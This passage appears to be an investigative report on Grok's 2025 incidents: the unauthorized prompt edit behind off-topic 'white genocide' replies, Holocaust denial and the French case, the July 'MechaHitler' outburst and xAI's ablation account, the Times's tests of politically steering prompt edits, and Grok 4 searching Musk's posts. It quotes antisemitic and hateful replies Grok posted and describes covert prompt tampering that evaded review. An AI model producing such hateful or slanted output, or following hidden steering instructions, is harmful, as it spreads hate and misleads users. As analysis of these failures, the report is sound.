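xAI did not name the person who made the change, and many people suspected Musk, its owner. He grew up in South Africa, had accused a major political party there of "actively promoting white genocide", and had called the country's ownership laws racist. Platformer reports that he posted several more claims about the persecution of white South Africans on 14 May, after the off-topic replies attracted attention.

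Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* found a more specific reason for the edit in an exchange from the day before. Musk had shared a video of a road lined with white crosses and added "So many crosses". Another user had said that each cross represented a murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok whether this was true, it replied that the crosses belonged to the Witkruis Monument and stood for murdered farmers of any race. Grok had publicly contradicted a post that Musk had endorsed, on the same subject as the next morning's edit.

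Others joked about how late Musk stays up, since the edit was made in the middle of the night in California. Gizmodo answered that he was traveling in the Middle East with Trump and that it was early afternoon in Qatar. This removes an objection to the theory that Musk made the edit himself, but it isn't evidence for the theory, because an employee could also have been traveling or working late. Gizmodo also cited a 2023 Platformer report that Musk had flown to Twitter's headquarters and demanded changes to its algorithm after a Super Bowl post by President Joe Biden got more views than his own. That report shows that Musk had intervened in a product for personal reasons before, though he reportedly did so by giving his staff orders.

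None of this is direct evidence, and Gizmodo wrote that it had no proof of Musk's involvement. The site suggested that employees might have seen Grok correct their boss and decided to tilt it in his favor. This explanation fits the same facts and resembles Mowshowitz's idea of "anticipatory compliance" from February. VentureBeat considered a disgruntled employee or a badly managed experiment equally possible. The replies embarrassed Musk, but either a saboteur or an employee clumsily trying to help him could have produced them, so they don't help to choose among these explanations.

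Marlow Stern, a writer at Rolling Stone, asked Grok whether Musk was the rogue employee. Grok answered that he probably was not, since the "big boss" would not need to "sneak around like some intern". Grok had no inside information, but the argument is reasonable, because an order from the owner would hardly be unauthorized. If xAI's statement is accurate, it counts against the theory that Musk gave the order. But xAI belonged to Musk, had not named anyone else and had published nothing that would let an outsider check its statement. Musk had not commented when Platformer published.

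The evidence suggests that Musk had a plausible motive and the power to have the change made, but much the same is true of anyone at xAI who could edit the prompt and wanted to please him.

### The Holocaust replies

On 15 May, the day after the South Africa replies, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder, citing Rolling Stone, reports that Grok attributed the figure of six million to "mainstream" sources and suggested that someone might have manipulated it for political reasons. Historians base the figure on Nazi records and population data, and it is not in serious dispute.

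Some accounts treat Grok's Holocaust denial and its South Africa replies as one incident. In July, NPR mentioned both together and wrote that xAI had blamed "the incident" on the unauthorized modification. OECD's *Grok AI chatbot spreads false white genocide claims and Holocaust denial* (2025), an incident database entry whose summary is marked as AI-generated, also combines them. But xAI's statement concerns a change on 14 May and one "specific response on a political topic", and does not mention the Holocaust. The Decoder wrote on 19 May that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected.

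The Decoder thought the edit and the Holocaust reply could be connected. If the text that Grok gave Tufekci was genuine, the edit included a general instruction to distrust mainstream narratives, and Grok could have applied it to the Holocaust without anyone intending it. The word "mainstream" in the Holocaust reply is consistent with this explanation. This would be a more serious failure than the off-topic replies, because a vague instruction would have changed Grok's answers on a subject that whoever wrote it may never have considered.

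The timing counts against the unauthorized edit as the cause of the Holocaust reply. The South Africa replies had stopped by Thursday morning, which suggests that xAI had already removed the edit. It could have caused the Holocaust reply only if part of it was still in place. A simpler explanation is that Grok's ordinary prompt included an instruction to be "extremely skeptical". A model that follows this literally might question a well-established death toll without any unauthorized change. When The Decoder checked on 21 May, Grok was using mainstream academic sources on both subjects. That improvement doesn't settle the cause, because xAI could have adjusted the ordinary prompt in the meantime.

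### The French investigation

French prosecutors are investigating Grok over Holocaust denial, which is a crime in France, because of a later post. In November 2025, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau had been designed for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. HotNews.ro's *Franța anchetează platforma X și pentru „comentariile care neagă Holocaustul* reports that the post was still online two days later and had a million views. The French Human Rights League and the anti-racism group SOS Racisme announced complaints. NDTV's *French Prosecutors Seek Charges Against Elon Musk's X Over Child Abuse Content* reports that Grok later wrote that the post was wrong.

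The Paris prosecutor's office added the post to an investigation of X that it had opened in January 2025, after complaints about biased algorithms on the network. The office said it would also examine how the AI worked. Reuters' *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk’s X* (2026) lists the later additions, including child sexual abuse images on X and sexual deepfakes that Grok generated. In February 2026, police searched X's Paris office. Prosecutors then summoned Musk and former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino to voluntary interviews on 20 April. Neither appeared, but prosecutors said the inquiry could continue without them. In July 2025, Musk had dismissed the initial accusations as "politically motivated".

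On 6 May 2026, Paris prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges. Their statement (Parquet de Paris, 2026) lists nine suspected offenses, the last of which is denial of a crime against humanity "facilitated" by Grok. They asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp, xAI and its holding company under formal investigation. In French law, this step makes someone a formal suspect and may or may not lead to a trial. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) explains that if those named ignored a summons, the judges could issue a warrant with the same effect.

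Newswav, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the US Justice Department told French investigators it would not assist their investigation of X. According to *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026), Johanna Brousse, the magistrate who heads the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling in late August 2026 for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, this time in a forthcoming book. The judges had apparently not yet done so.

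## July 2025: the code update that preceded the antisemitic replies

On 8 July 2025, the @grok bot praised Adolf Hitler, repeated antisemitic stereotypes and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off the bot's text replies that afternoon. xAI had blamed a person for Grok's behavior in February and May, but this time it blamed a code update that had put retired instructions back into the bot's prompt. Its explanation was much more detailed than the earlier ones, but it did not mention another prompt change that xAI had published shortly before the update.

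### Two sequences of events

Musk had been unhappy with Grok for weeks and had accused it of "parroting legacy media". On 21 June he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use in training Grok. According to Czopek, the replies included claims that secondhand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of deaths. On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference.

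xAI then published a new version of the prompt. It told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated.

Sources disagree about the date of the change. JNS's *Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic, violent content* gives Sunday, 6 July, and according to a New York Times analysis summarized in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the instruction was in place by that day. Lucas Hansen of CivAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that xAI made the change on Monday, 7 July. Time zones may explain the difference if xAI published the lines late on Sunday evening in California, when it was already Monday farther east. The date in the public repository would not show when the bot started using the lines, because xAI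 copied its prompts there by hand, as Willison noted.

xAI described a different sequence late on Friday, 11 July, in a long statement posted from the Grok account. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the central passages, and a Dutch web page, *groks instructies*, reproduces most of the rest. In the statement, xAI traced the replies to an update at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July.

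| Pacific time | What the public could see | What xAI described later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces an improved Grok | |
| 6 or 7 July | The published prompt gains the "politically incorrect" line | |
| 7 July, about 11 PM | | An update to upstream code adds retired instructions to the prompt |
| 8 July, morning | News coverage of a tilt to the right | Staff notice "undesired responses" and start investigating |
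| 8 July, about 3 PM | Grok disowns its earlier posts | xAI disables the bot at 3:13 PM |
| 8 July, about 4 PM | The Grok account announces that xAI is removing posts | |
| 8 July, later | The "politically incorrect" line disappears from the published prompt | |
| 9 July | Musk launches Grok 4 | |
| 11 July, late evening | xAI apologizes | |

The two sequences are consistent where they can be compared. Czopek puts Grok's disavowal at around 6 PM Eastern time, a few minutes before the shutdown that xAI reported. *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise* reports that the "politically incorrect" line was still in the published prompt after the text replies had ended, and Michigan Public reports that xAI removed it the same day. So the line was in the published prompt the whole time the update was live. xAI is the only source for the 11 PM starting time.

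xAI also said that the update had been active for 16 hours, which is almost exactly the time between 11 PM and 3:13 PM. The update was therefore still live when xAI turned the bot off. In May, the off-topic replies stopped while the bot kept running, which was some evidence that removing a prompt edit had cured them. In July the replies stopped because the bot stopped, so the timing gives outsiders no such evidence. It also shows that the bot kept posting for at least three hours after xAI's staff had noticed the problem, since they noticed it in the morning.

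### The replies of 8 July

Many of the worst replies concerned "Cindy Steinberg", the name on a troll account that had called children killed in the Texas floods "future fascists". When a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot, it said she was Cindy Steinberg, though her name tag showed another name. It then remarked on her surname, ending with "every damn time", a phrase antisemites use to blame Jews for whatever is wrong (quoted in Maginative, 2025). When a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. In another reply, it described camps as an effective measure (quoted in Czopek).

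"MechaHitler" is a villain in the 1992 video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. In *No, Grok, No*, Mowshowitz discusses an exchange in which a user apparently offered Grok a choice between that name and a mocking Jewish one. He thinks it is a stretch to say that Grok proclaimed itself MechaHitler, "but only a bit", because he believes the trick would not have worked on any other chatbot.

Other replies had nothing to do with Jews. Grok wrote violent sexual fantasies about Will Stancil, a Minnesota policy researcher, who publicly invited lawyers to sue X. In Polish, it attacked Prime Minister Donald Tusk in obscene terms but also criticized his right-wing opponents.

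Nobody outside xAI knows how common such replies were. Mowshowitz accepted that the circulating examples were cherry-picked, and he noted that Grok was still giving ordinary answers, including one that blamed Trump for weakening the National Weather Service. He also warned that posts can contain invisible text, so a screenshot may leave out part of what the user asked for. Even a very rare behavior would have produced plenty of screenshots. The bot probably reached about 26,000 replies an hour in late August, and at that rate a behavior that occurred once in 10,000 replies would have appeared about 40 times in 16 hours. July's traffic was probably lower, but not by enough to change this conclusion.

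### How the retired instructions worked, according to xAI

xAI said that the update had triggered "an unintended action" that appended a set of deprecated instructions to what the bot's model read. Deprecated instructions are old prompt lines that a company has stopped using but left in the code. xAI did not describe the action itself, which could have been as small as a changed setting.

The statement lists eleven appended lines. Some were harmless, such as instructions to reply in the language of the post and not to promise users any action. One described Grok as "maximally based". "Based" is internet slang, used especially on the political right, to praise people who state unfashionable opinions without apology. Another line told Grok to mention any news or world event related to the post. That line might help explain why Grok connected a screenshot of a woman with the Texas floods, although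 xAI didn't list it among the causes.

To find the causes, xAI ran what it called "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, engineers remove one component at a time to find which one causes an effect. Here they would run a thread that had produced a hateful reply through the model with all eleven lines, then again with each line removed in turn. Because a model's answers vary, they would need many runs of each version. If hateful replies become much rarer when one line is missing, that line is probably contributing to them.

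xAI identified three "operative lines":

- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend" the politically correct.
- Grok should work out the "tone, context and language" of a post and match them in its answer.
- Grok should answer "just like a human" and be engaging, without repeating information from the original post.

According to xAI, these lines sometimes led the bot to set aside its "core values" to be engaging. xAI said they also led the bot to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

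An invented thread shows how this could build up. A user complains that her city's buses are late again and adds, "Typical Eastvale drivers," referring to a poor district. A second user tags Grok and asks whether this is true. Under ordinary instructions, Grok might answer that roadworks caused most of the delays and that there are no figures on where drivers live.

The retired lines add instructions to match the post's sneering tone and not to repeat what the post already contains, so the model has to add something. They also describe the model as unafraid to offend people. "Eastvale drivers think the timetable is fiction" fits all of these lines better than a remark about roadworks does.

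The bot posts that reply to the thread. When a third user asks Grok what the city should do about "these people", the code collects the original sneer, Grok's sneer and the new hostile question. The model is supposed to match this tone, and it also tends to stay consistent with earlier text under its own name. Since it still has to say something new, the easiest addition is something harsher, perhaps that the city should fire everyone from Eastvale. Then someone shares a screenshot, and other users start new threads to see how far Grok will go. A calm correction at the first step would have had the opposite effect, because the code would have included it in every later request in the thread.

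xAI's explanation is plausible on this point. Most requests to the bot come inside existing threads, and an instruction to mirror them is risky on a network where some threads are full of abuse. It also fits the Polish replies. An instruction that favored right-wing opinions would not explain why Grok criticized politicians on both sides, but an instruction to match the tone of whoever was asking could. Reports that only the public bot misbehaved point the same way. Mowshowitz found no reports of similar answers in the private chat, and xAI said that no other service using its models was affected.

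### The retired lines and the published line

xAI's statement did not mention the "politically incorrect" line that the company had added to the published prompt and removed again after the outburst. Many people had suspected that line first. Willison's "best guess" on 10 July was that it and the instruction about biased media were the root of the problem. Alex Mahadevan, an AI expert at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. If a company turns up the dial for political incorrectness, he said, it will get "a flood of politically incorrect posts".

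The dates suggest that the published line was not the only cause. It had been public since 6 or 7 July, but the praise for Hitler that reporters documented dates from 8 July. If the line had been enough, similar replies would probably have appeared on Monday, 7 July, before the update. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found that xAI put the line back a week later, in the prompt for Grok 4, so the company evidently did not consider it the main cause.

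But the retired lines probably don't explain everything either, because Grok's answers had begun to change before the update. In one exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Grok wrote that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A user in the same discussion objected that the published prompts "haven't changed". If she had checked the current version, Grok gave that answer before xAI published the new lines, and so before the update. In that case, either Grok was already using instructions that xAI hadn't published yet, or something other than the prompt had changed.

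Another thread began with a viral post claiming that movies become almost impossible to enjoy "once you know". When asked what there was to know, Grok listed propaganda and "anti-white stereotypes". A user then asked whether a particular group was behind this, and Grok answered that "Jewish executives" dominated the major studios and that critics thought this influenced films. Mowshowitz places this thread between the partisan answers and the praise for Hitler. If it happened before 11 PM on 7 July, Grok was already following users toward antisemitic conclusions without the retired lines.

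xAI could have separated the two causes by including the published line in its ablations. It would have had to run the same threads with four versions of the prompt. The figures in this table are invented.

| Version of the prompt | Hateful replies per 1,000 threads |
|---|---|
| Neither the published line nor the retired lines | 1 |
| Published line only | 4 |
| Retired lines only | 15 |
| Both | 80 |

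On 8 July the bot was presumably running the last version. With these figures, an engineer who deleted only the retired lines would see the number fall from 80 to 4 and might conclude that they were the cause. A colleague who deleted only the published line would see it fall from 80 to 15 and might blame that line instead. Both would be partly right, because most of the harm would come from the combination. The two instructions could well have reinforced each other. The published line allowed politically incorrect claims only if Grok could substantiate them, while the retired line told Grok not to worry about giving offense, without requiring evidence.

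xAI wrote that it had looked for the harmful language "in the instructions", apparently meaning the appended ones. It published no rates, no number of runs and no sample threads, and it did not say whether the published line was in the prompt during the tests. Removing one line at a time can also miss a cause. If two lines both encourage the model to imitate users, deleting either one may change little because the other still has the same effect. xAI would have had to remove lines in pairs as well.

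At least one other change was a possible cause of the antisemitic replies. Wyatt Walls, who had shared the February instruction, wrote on 8 July that xAI had made "a much larger change" to the prompt two days earlier, removing lines that told Grok to be cautious about X posts and web search results. Without those lines, Grok would be more likely to rely on posts in a thread. xAI blamed a very similar weakness on the retired code, which it said had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts".

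After removing the retired lines, xAI simulated the threads that had triggered the bad replies and confirmed that "the issue was resolved". This was a sensible test of the repair but weaker evidence of the cause, because xAI had by then also deleted the "politically incorrect" line and may have connected a new model to the bot. If the simulations included those changes, they could also have contributed to the better answers.

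The origin of the retired lines is also hard to establish. One was certainly old, because *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* shows that the first prompts xAI published, in May, told Grok to be "extremely skeptical". But Willison found that the line about people who are politically correct appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI may have retired it before May, or it may have been in unpublished code. Either way, a reader of the public repository on 8 July would have seen the "politically incorrect" line and none of the three that xAI blamed.

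The retired lines most likely turned an already more provocative bot into an extreme one. If so, xAI's account is accurate but incomplete, because it left out the one contributing change that the company had plainly made on purpose.

### Hateful replies without provocation

On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reports that he also blamed "a system prompt regression". A software regression is a fault that an update introduces into something that used to work, so this matches the explanation xAI gave two days later. But Musk, too, said the fault had allowed people to manipulate Grok.

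xAI's statement also drew attention to users. The company said that it had disabled the bot because of "increased abusive usage" and had rebuilt the system "to prevent further abuse". In a passage quoted in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025), it thanked the X users who had helped it "identify the abuse of @grok functionality".

The historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok into posting offensive content. *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist & antisemitic posts* (Ha, 2025) reports that he called the explanations from Musk and xAI "easily falsified" in a Bluesky post. Engadget likewise reports that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references.

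The Steinberg reply supports Johnston. The user had asked who was in a picture, and Grok itself brought up the surname. Other posts in the thread may have influenced the tone of the reply, and there could have been hidden text, but the request was ordinary, and the bot should have been able to handle it. The evidence from the movie thread is more mixed. The first post was an insinuation and one user asked a leading question, but Grok was the first to mention Jews.

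Johnston's objection weakens Musk's explanation more than xAI's. Musk said only that Grok had complied too readily, which doesn't explain why it volunteered a remark about a Jewish surname. xAI also said that the retired lines could produce "unethical or controversial opinions to engage the user", which doesn't require a hateful thread. A model told to be engaging, add something new and not worry about offending people may well post a provocative meme unprompted. xAI would still have to explain why Grok chose that particular meme. The three lines do not mention Jews or Hitler, so the model must have taken those associations from its training or from posts it retrieved.

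### Whether the model was at fault

Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, thought it "very credulous" to blame a prompt update. He argued that a small prompt change can't push other companies' models into Nazism and rape fantasies, and that if it could do so to xAI's, the company had taken a much looser approach to the safety of the model itself. Mowshowitz was also confident that adding the published line to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have produced anything like this. Both wrote before xAI revealed the retired lines, which were more provocative than the line they had in mind. But Bicking's point about model safety does not depend on which line was responsible. Post-training should give a model dispositions that survive a bad prompt, and Grok's did not prevent it from recommending Hitler.

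xAI called the update "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok". Literally, this means only that the company had changed something other than the model. JNS took it to mean that the model had not caused the behavior, which is a stronger claim and one that xAI's evidence could not support. The company could have tested it by giving the same threads and instructions to a competitor's model. If that model had refused or answered politely, the difference would have come from Grok.

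xAI had also described the problem differently on 8 July. In the post about removing Grok's replies, which Mowshowitz quotes, it said that feedback from users allowed it to "update the model where training could be improved". That was a hurried statement made before the investigation, so it isn't strong evidence that training was the cause. It does show that xAI's first public response included the model among the things to fix.

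In a post dated 12 July, Musk wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a "woke" Grok and "mechahitler". He said he had spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (the foundation model is the model as it comes out of initial training). According to Maginative, he expected the next foundation model, which he called V7, to be much better.

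Musk's remark about the system prompt seems to contradict xAI's statement, but the two probably concern different models. Czopek and Willison both identify the model behind the 8 July replies as Grok 3, and Musk's "too compliant" remark was about those replies. By 12 July xAI had released Grok 4, which also gave the name MechaHitler when users asked for its surname. Musk didn't name a version, but someone adjusting a system prompt that week was more likely to be working on Grok 4. He was also describing a general difficulty with training data, which could have affected both models, so his remark is indirect evidence about 8 July. It does weaken the impression that one piece of old code caused the whole problem, since Musk had tried to fix a related problem through the prompt and failed.

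In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read describes why Walls suspected that the bot was already running Grok 4 on 8 July. Early in the outburst, the bot answered a question about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk. When Grok 4 came out, users found that it often searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. The resemblance is suggestive, but Grok 3 might make the same mistake when mirroring a thread about Musk. If Walls is right, the normal behavior of the private chat is weaker evidence for xAI's account, because the private chat and the public bot would have been using different models.

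Read thought that the prompt and new training data had probably both contributed. He attributes antisemitic views to Musk, and thought a model trained to resemble Musk might pick them up too. Mowshowitz's default assumption was fine-tuning, with the prompt changes "helping things along". He also mentioned emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to give harmful answers in one narrow field, such as writing insecure code, starts giving them in many others. Musk's request for "politically incorrect" facts in June makes new training plausible, especially since so many of the submissions were false, but there is no direct evidence that xAI trained the bot's model on the submissions before 8 July. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* criticized xAI for publishing little about Grok's training data or alignment methods, which left outsiders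 with no means of checking.

The model was thus at least a necessary part of the cause, even if nobody had altered it that week. Instructions to be blunt and to match readers' tone lead to praise for Hitler only if the model responds to them that way.

### What xAI did not say about review

In May, xAI had called the change to Grok's prompt unauthorized, but in July it did not use that word or blame an employee. It wrote that an update "was implemented", without saying who had written it, who had approved it or what it was meant to do. As far as the statement shows, the author was authorized to make the change and didn't know that it would bring the old instructions back.

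xAI did describe its testing. Before releasing changes to the bot, it said, it follows "standard procedures to conduct evaluations and tests". It then gave the details for one kind of change, a new model version. Staff first test the model alone, then connect it to the bot and test the two together, including with deliberate attempts to provoke bad replies and with the range of personalities found on X.

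That procedure should have worked well for catching this problem. If hateful replies had been as common as in the last row of the invented table, a test with 300 provocative threads would have produced about 24 of them. If they had occurred in one thread in 1,000, the same test would have missed them about three times out of four. xAI did not say whether it had run these tests on the 7 July update. The company may have skipped them because the update changed neither the model nor the prompt file, run them and missed the problem, or tested the code in a setting where the unintended action didn't occur.

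The statement also doesn't mention code review. The update may not have been reviewed, or a second engineer may have approved it because its consequences weren't apparent from the code. xAI had promised in May that employees would no longer be able to modify the prompt without review, but it may not have counted an update to the code that assembles the prompt as a modification.

xAI's repairs suggest where it thought its defenses had failed. It deleted the appended instructions, restructured the system and promised to publish the bot's new prompt. It also added "observability systems", which let staff see what a running program is doing, and new checks before release. It gave no details of either, so it isn't clear whether an engineer would now see the full text that the code sends to the model.

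### Official and commercial consequences

The quickest legal response came from Turkey, where a court ordered the authorities to block access to Grok after it insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. The court also ordered the removal of 50 posts. Ha describes this as a ban on the chatbot, while Maginative writes that Turkey blocked some of its content. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison, so the replies about Erdoğan would have caused legal trouble there even without the antisemitic ones.

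Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's deputy prime minister and digital affairs minister, announced that he would ask the European Commission to investigate xAI over the insults to Tusk and other politicians. The request concerned the Digital Services Act, the European Union law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Gawkowski also acknowledged that Poland might end up blocking X.

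Digital Watch's *xAI issues apology over Grok’s offensive posts* reports that the Commission later ordered X to preserve its records on Grok. It attributes the order to sexualized deepfakes and Holocaust denial, which were separate controversies, so the July incident was at most part of the reason.

The Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, called the replies "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic, plain and simple". It urged AI companies to employ experts on extremist rhetoric and coded language. Linda Yaccarino resigned as chief executive of X on 9 July, but her announcement did not mention Grok. Ha writes that her departure had reportedly been months in the making.

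xAI lost at least one customer. A contract to give employees of the General Services Administration, the agency that handles purchasing for the US government, access to Grok fell through after the replies. The wider damage to its government business was small. By 14 July, less than a week after the shutdown, xAI had announced an agreement with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received similar ones. Tesla, Musk's car company, began putting Grok in its vehicles on 12 July, hours after the apology.

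Federal use of Grok grew considerably in 2026. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the military would bring Grok into its classified and unclassified networks, and promised that its AI would "not be woke". According to court filings in June, a government version of Grok was part of the Maven Smart System, which the military had used in strikes on Iran. By September, defense staff could also use a version called Grok for Government on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The General Services Administration, whose staff had lost their planned access in 2025, now has an agreement under which federal agencies can buy Grok for unclassified work at 42 cents per agency until March 2027.

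## Changes xAI made on purpose, and behavior no prompt asked for

xAI also edited Grok's prompt on purpose in 2025, sometimes after Musk had complained about an answer. In September The New York Times published an analysis of how those edits had changed Grok's politics. But xAI's edits don't account for everything that embarrassed the company that year. In July users found Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own, although its prompt did not mention him.

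### How the Times measured the edits

The Times took 41 political questions from NORC at the University of Chicago, a research organization. Reporters put them to Grok through its API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to the model. API customers can write their own system prompt, so the reporters could supply the prompts xAI had used at different dates and, according to The Decoder, effectively recreate Grok's older behavior. Heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that they asked the questions repeatedly. Repetition matters because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

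By 11 July the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. The answers to about a third had moved to the left, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage quoted by FlowingData.

The totals alone are fairly weak evidence of a push to the right. Suppose that 21 answers moved right, 14 moved left and six stayed where they were. If each answer that moved had been equally likely to go either way, at least 21 of the 35 would still have moved right about 16% of the time. The split by subject and the order of events are harder to attribute to chance.

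| Date of the prompt | What xAI changed | What Grok answered in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Starting point | It won't say whether the left or the right has been more violent since 2016 |
| 6 July | Adds the "politically incorrect" line | It associates the left with "more violent incidents" |
| 8 July | Removes the line | Answers shift significantly to the left, and the number of genders is "potentially infinite" |
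| 11 July | Tells Grok not to "blindly trust" mainstream media | Answers shift back to the right, and there are only two genders |

Grok's answers shifted to the right after xAI added the line, to the left after it removed the line, and to the right again after it added new instructions about the media, so the edits very likely caused the changes. The answers about gender don't represent the overall pattern well, though, because most of the answers that shifted on social questions went in the opposite direction.

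The Times's tests isolate the effect of the prompt, provided the reporters used the same model throughout. They also tested Grok without any of xAI's prompts, as business customers can use it. On the same questions, it gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Much of the public Grok's slant in 2025 therefore seems to have come from the prompt.

The method can't show what users of X read. If someone asks the live bot about political violence under a post claiming that left-wing attacks are surging, the model's input includes that post and perhaps search results that support the claim. xAI also released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, between two of the prompts in the table, and a test that holds the model constant misses any effect of that change. It also misses instructions that never reached the published file, including the retired lines that xAI blamed for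 the antisemitic replies of 8 July.

This last gap makes the Times's results useful for judging xAI's account of July. If the reporters used the published prompt of 6 July, they tested the "politically incorrect" line without the retired lines, and it still changed Grok's political answers. That supports the suspicion that the line contributed to the outburst, but the survey covered government and the economy, so it can't show whether the line would have led Grok to praise Hitler.

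### Edits that followed Musk's complaints

In June, a user on X objected that Grok was too progressive because it had said violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly". The Decoder notes that several studies support that claim. Musk's "legacy media" complaint was about this answer, and he promised to fix it. With the July prompt, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

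The two answers could both be true, because one is about deaths and the other is about the number of incidents. A correction aimed at accuracy would have had Grok report both measures. Grok's new answer used the measure that favored the right, though nothing in the published line told it to.

In another exchange, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk was displeased and said he would "fix that by morning". The next day Grok's answer was "low fertility rates", one of Musk's favorite causes. WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts this in its introduction to an interview with Times reporter Kate Conger.

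The timing strongly suggests that somebody at xAI did what Musk had promised, but it doesn't show how. An employee could have written an instruction about this question, or a general instruction could have changed the answer along with many others. Grok reads posts on X, where users had presumably been discussing Musk's complaint overnight, so the search results might also have pointed toward his view. To separate these causes, a tester would have needed the prompts from both days and a way to run them with search switched off.

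xAI couldn't steer Grok precisely. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that it is "not that easy to control", and that Grok criticizes Musk's positions every day (eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* quotes him). The third of the answers that moved left support him. One possible reason is that an instruction to distrust the media and think independently doesn't tell a model what to conclude. On abortion, it may simply have left Grok relying more on what it had learned in training, and that may have been more liberal than the articles it would otherwise have cited. A reader of the prompt could hardly have predicted this.

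xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line from the @grok bot's prompt on 8 July, but on 11 July Willison (2025), in *Grok*, was surprised to find the same sentence in the prompt of Grok 4's chat assistant. According to The Decoder, xAI on 15 July restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers. MediaPost described the line as returning in the Grok 4 prompt, where Willison had already seen it. These accounts are consistent if xAI had removed the line only from the bot's prompt, kept it in the assistant's, and restored it to the bot's once the bot ran on Grok 4.

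### Whether a developer may set a chatbot's politics

xAI describes its aim as "political neutrality" and a "maximally truth-seeking" AI. The Grok 4 prompt that *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces also asks for a truth-seeking, nonpartisan viewpoint. *Don't Change My View* (2025) is a paper on detecting ideological edits to a chatbot, and one of its experiments compared Grok 4's real prompt with a copy rewritten to favor a conservative Christian worldview. The paper's detection method worked on this long commercial prompt too.

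There is a reasonable case for xAI's edits. Every developer has to decide which political questions have a right answer and when a chatbot should refuse to take a side, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents explaining their choices. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites a study in which 25 of 26 models fell in the left-libertarian quarter of a political questionnaire. If Grok started there too, moving it to the right could have brought it closer to the center. Newspapers also have political leanings, and few people think their owners should be forbidden to have them. Musk was open about wanting an alternative to "woke" chatbots, and xAI published the prompt edits.

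But this defense works better for a chatbot that its owner calls conservative than for one he calls neutral. xAI could have justified its edits by showing that Grok had been wrong, or that it treated the two parties differently when the facts were alike. In the Times's examples, however, xAI changed Grok after one answer annoyed Musk. The comparison with a newspaper is also limited because, as Timoneda points out, a newspaper prints the same text for all its readers, while a chatbot writes a separate answer for each user, who can't see the answers others get.

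Nothing suggests that the edits were unauthorized. xAI's owner had announced that he wanted changes like these. The Times's tests do not show whether a second person checked the new lines before release.

### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, was the first to notice that Grok 4 consulted Musk's posts, according to Gizmodo. He asked which side it supported "in the Israel vs. Palestine conflict" and demanded a one-word answer. While the model was working, the screen showed "Considering Elon Musk's views". Grok went through 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages and answered "Israel".

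Willison bought a subscription and got the same result on his first attempt. In the trace, the visible record of the model's reasoning, Grok wrote that it had no personal opinions and that the question was controversial, so a search might help. It then searched X for Musk's posts containing the words Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, writing that it was looking at his views "to see if they guide the answer". Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a more explicit trace, in which Grok wrote that "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered".

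Although a trace isn't always a faithful account of why a model gave an answer, these searches were actions the software carried out, and Willison could list the 19 posts they returned. Those posts became part of the model's input, so they could influence the answer even if the model had no settled tendency to agree with Musk.

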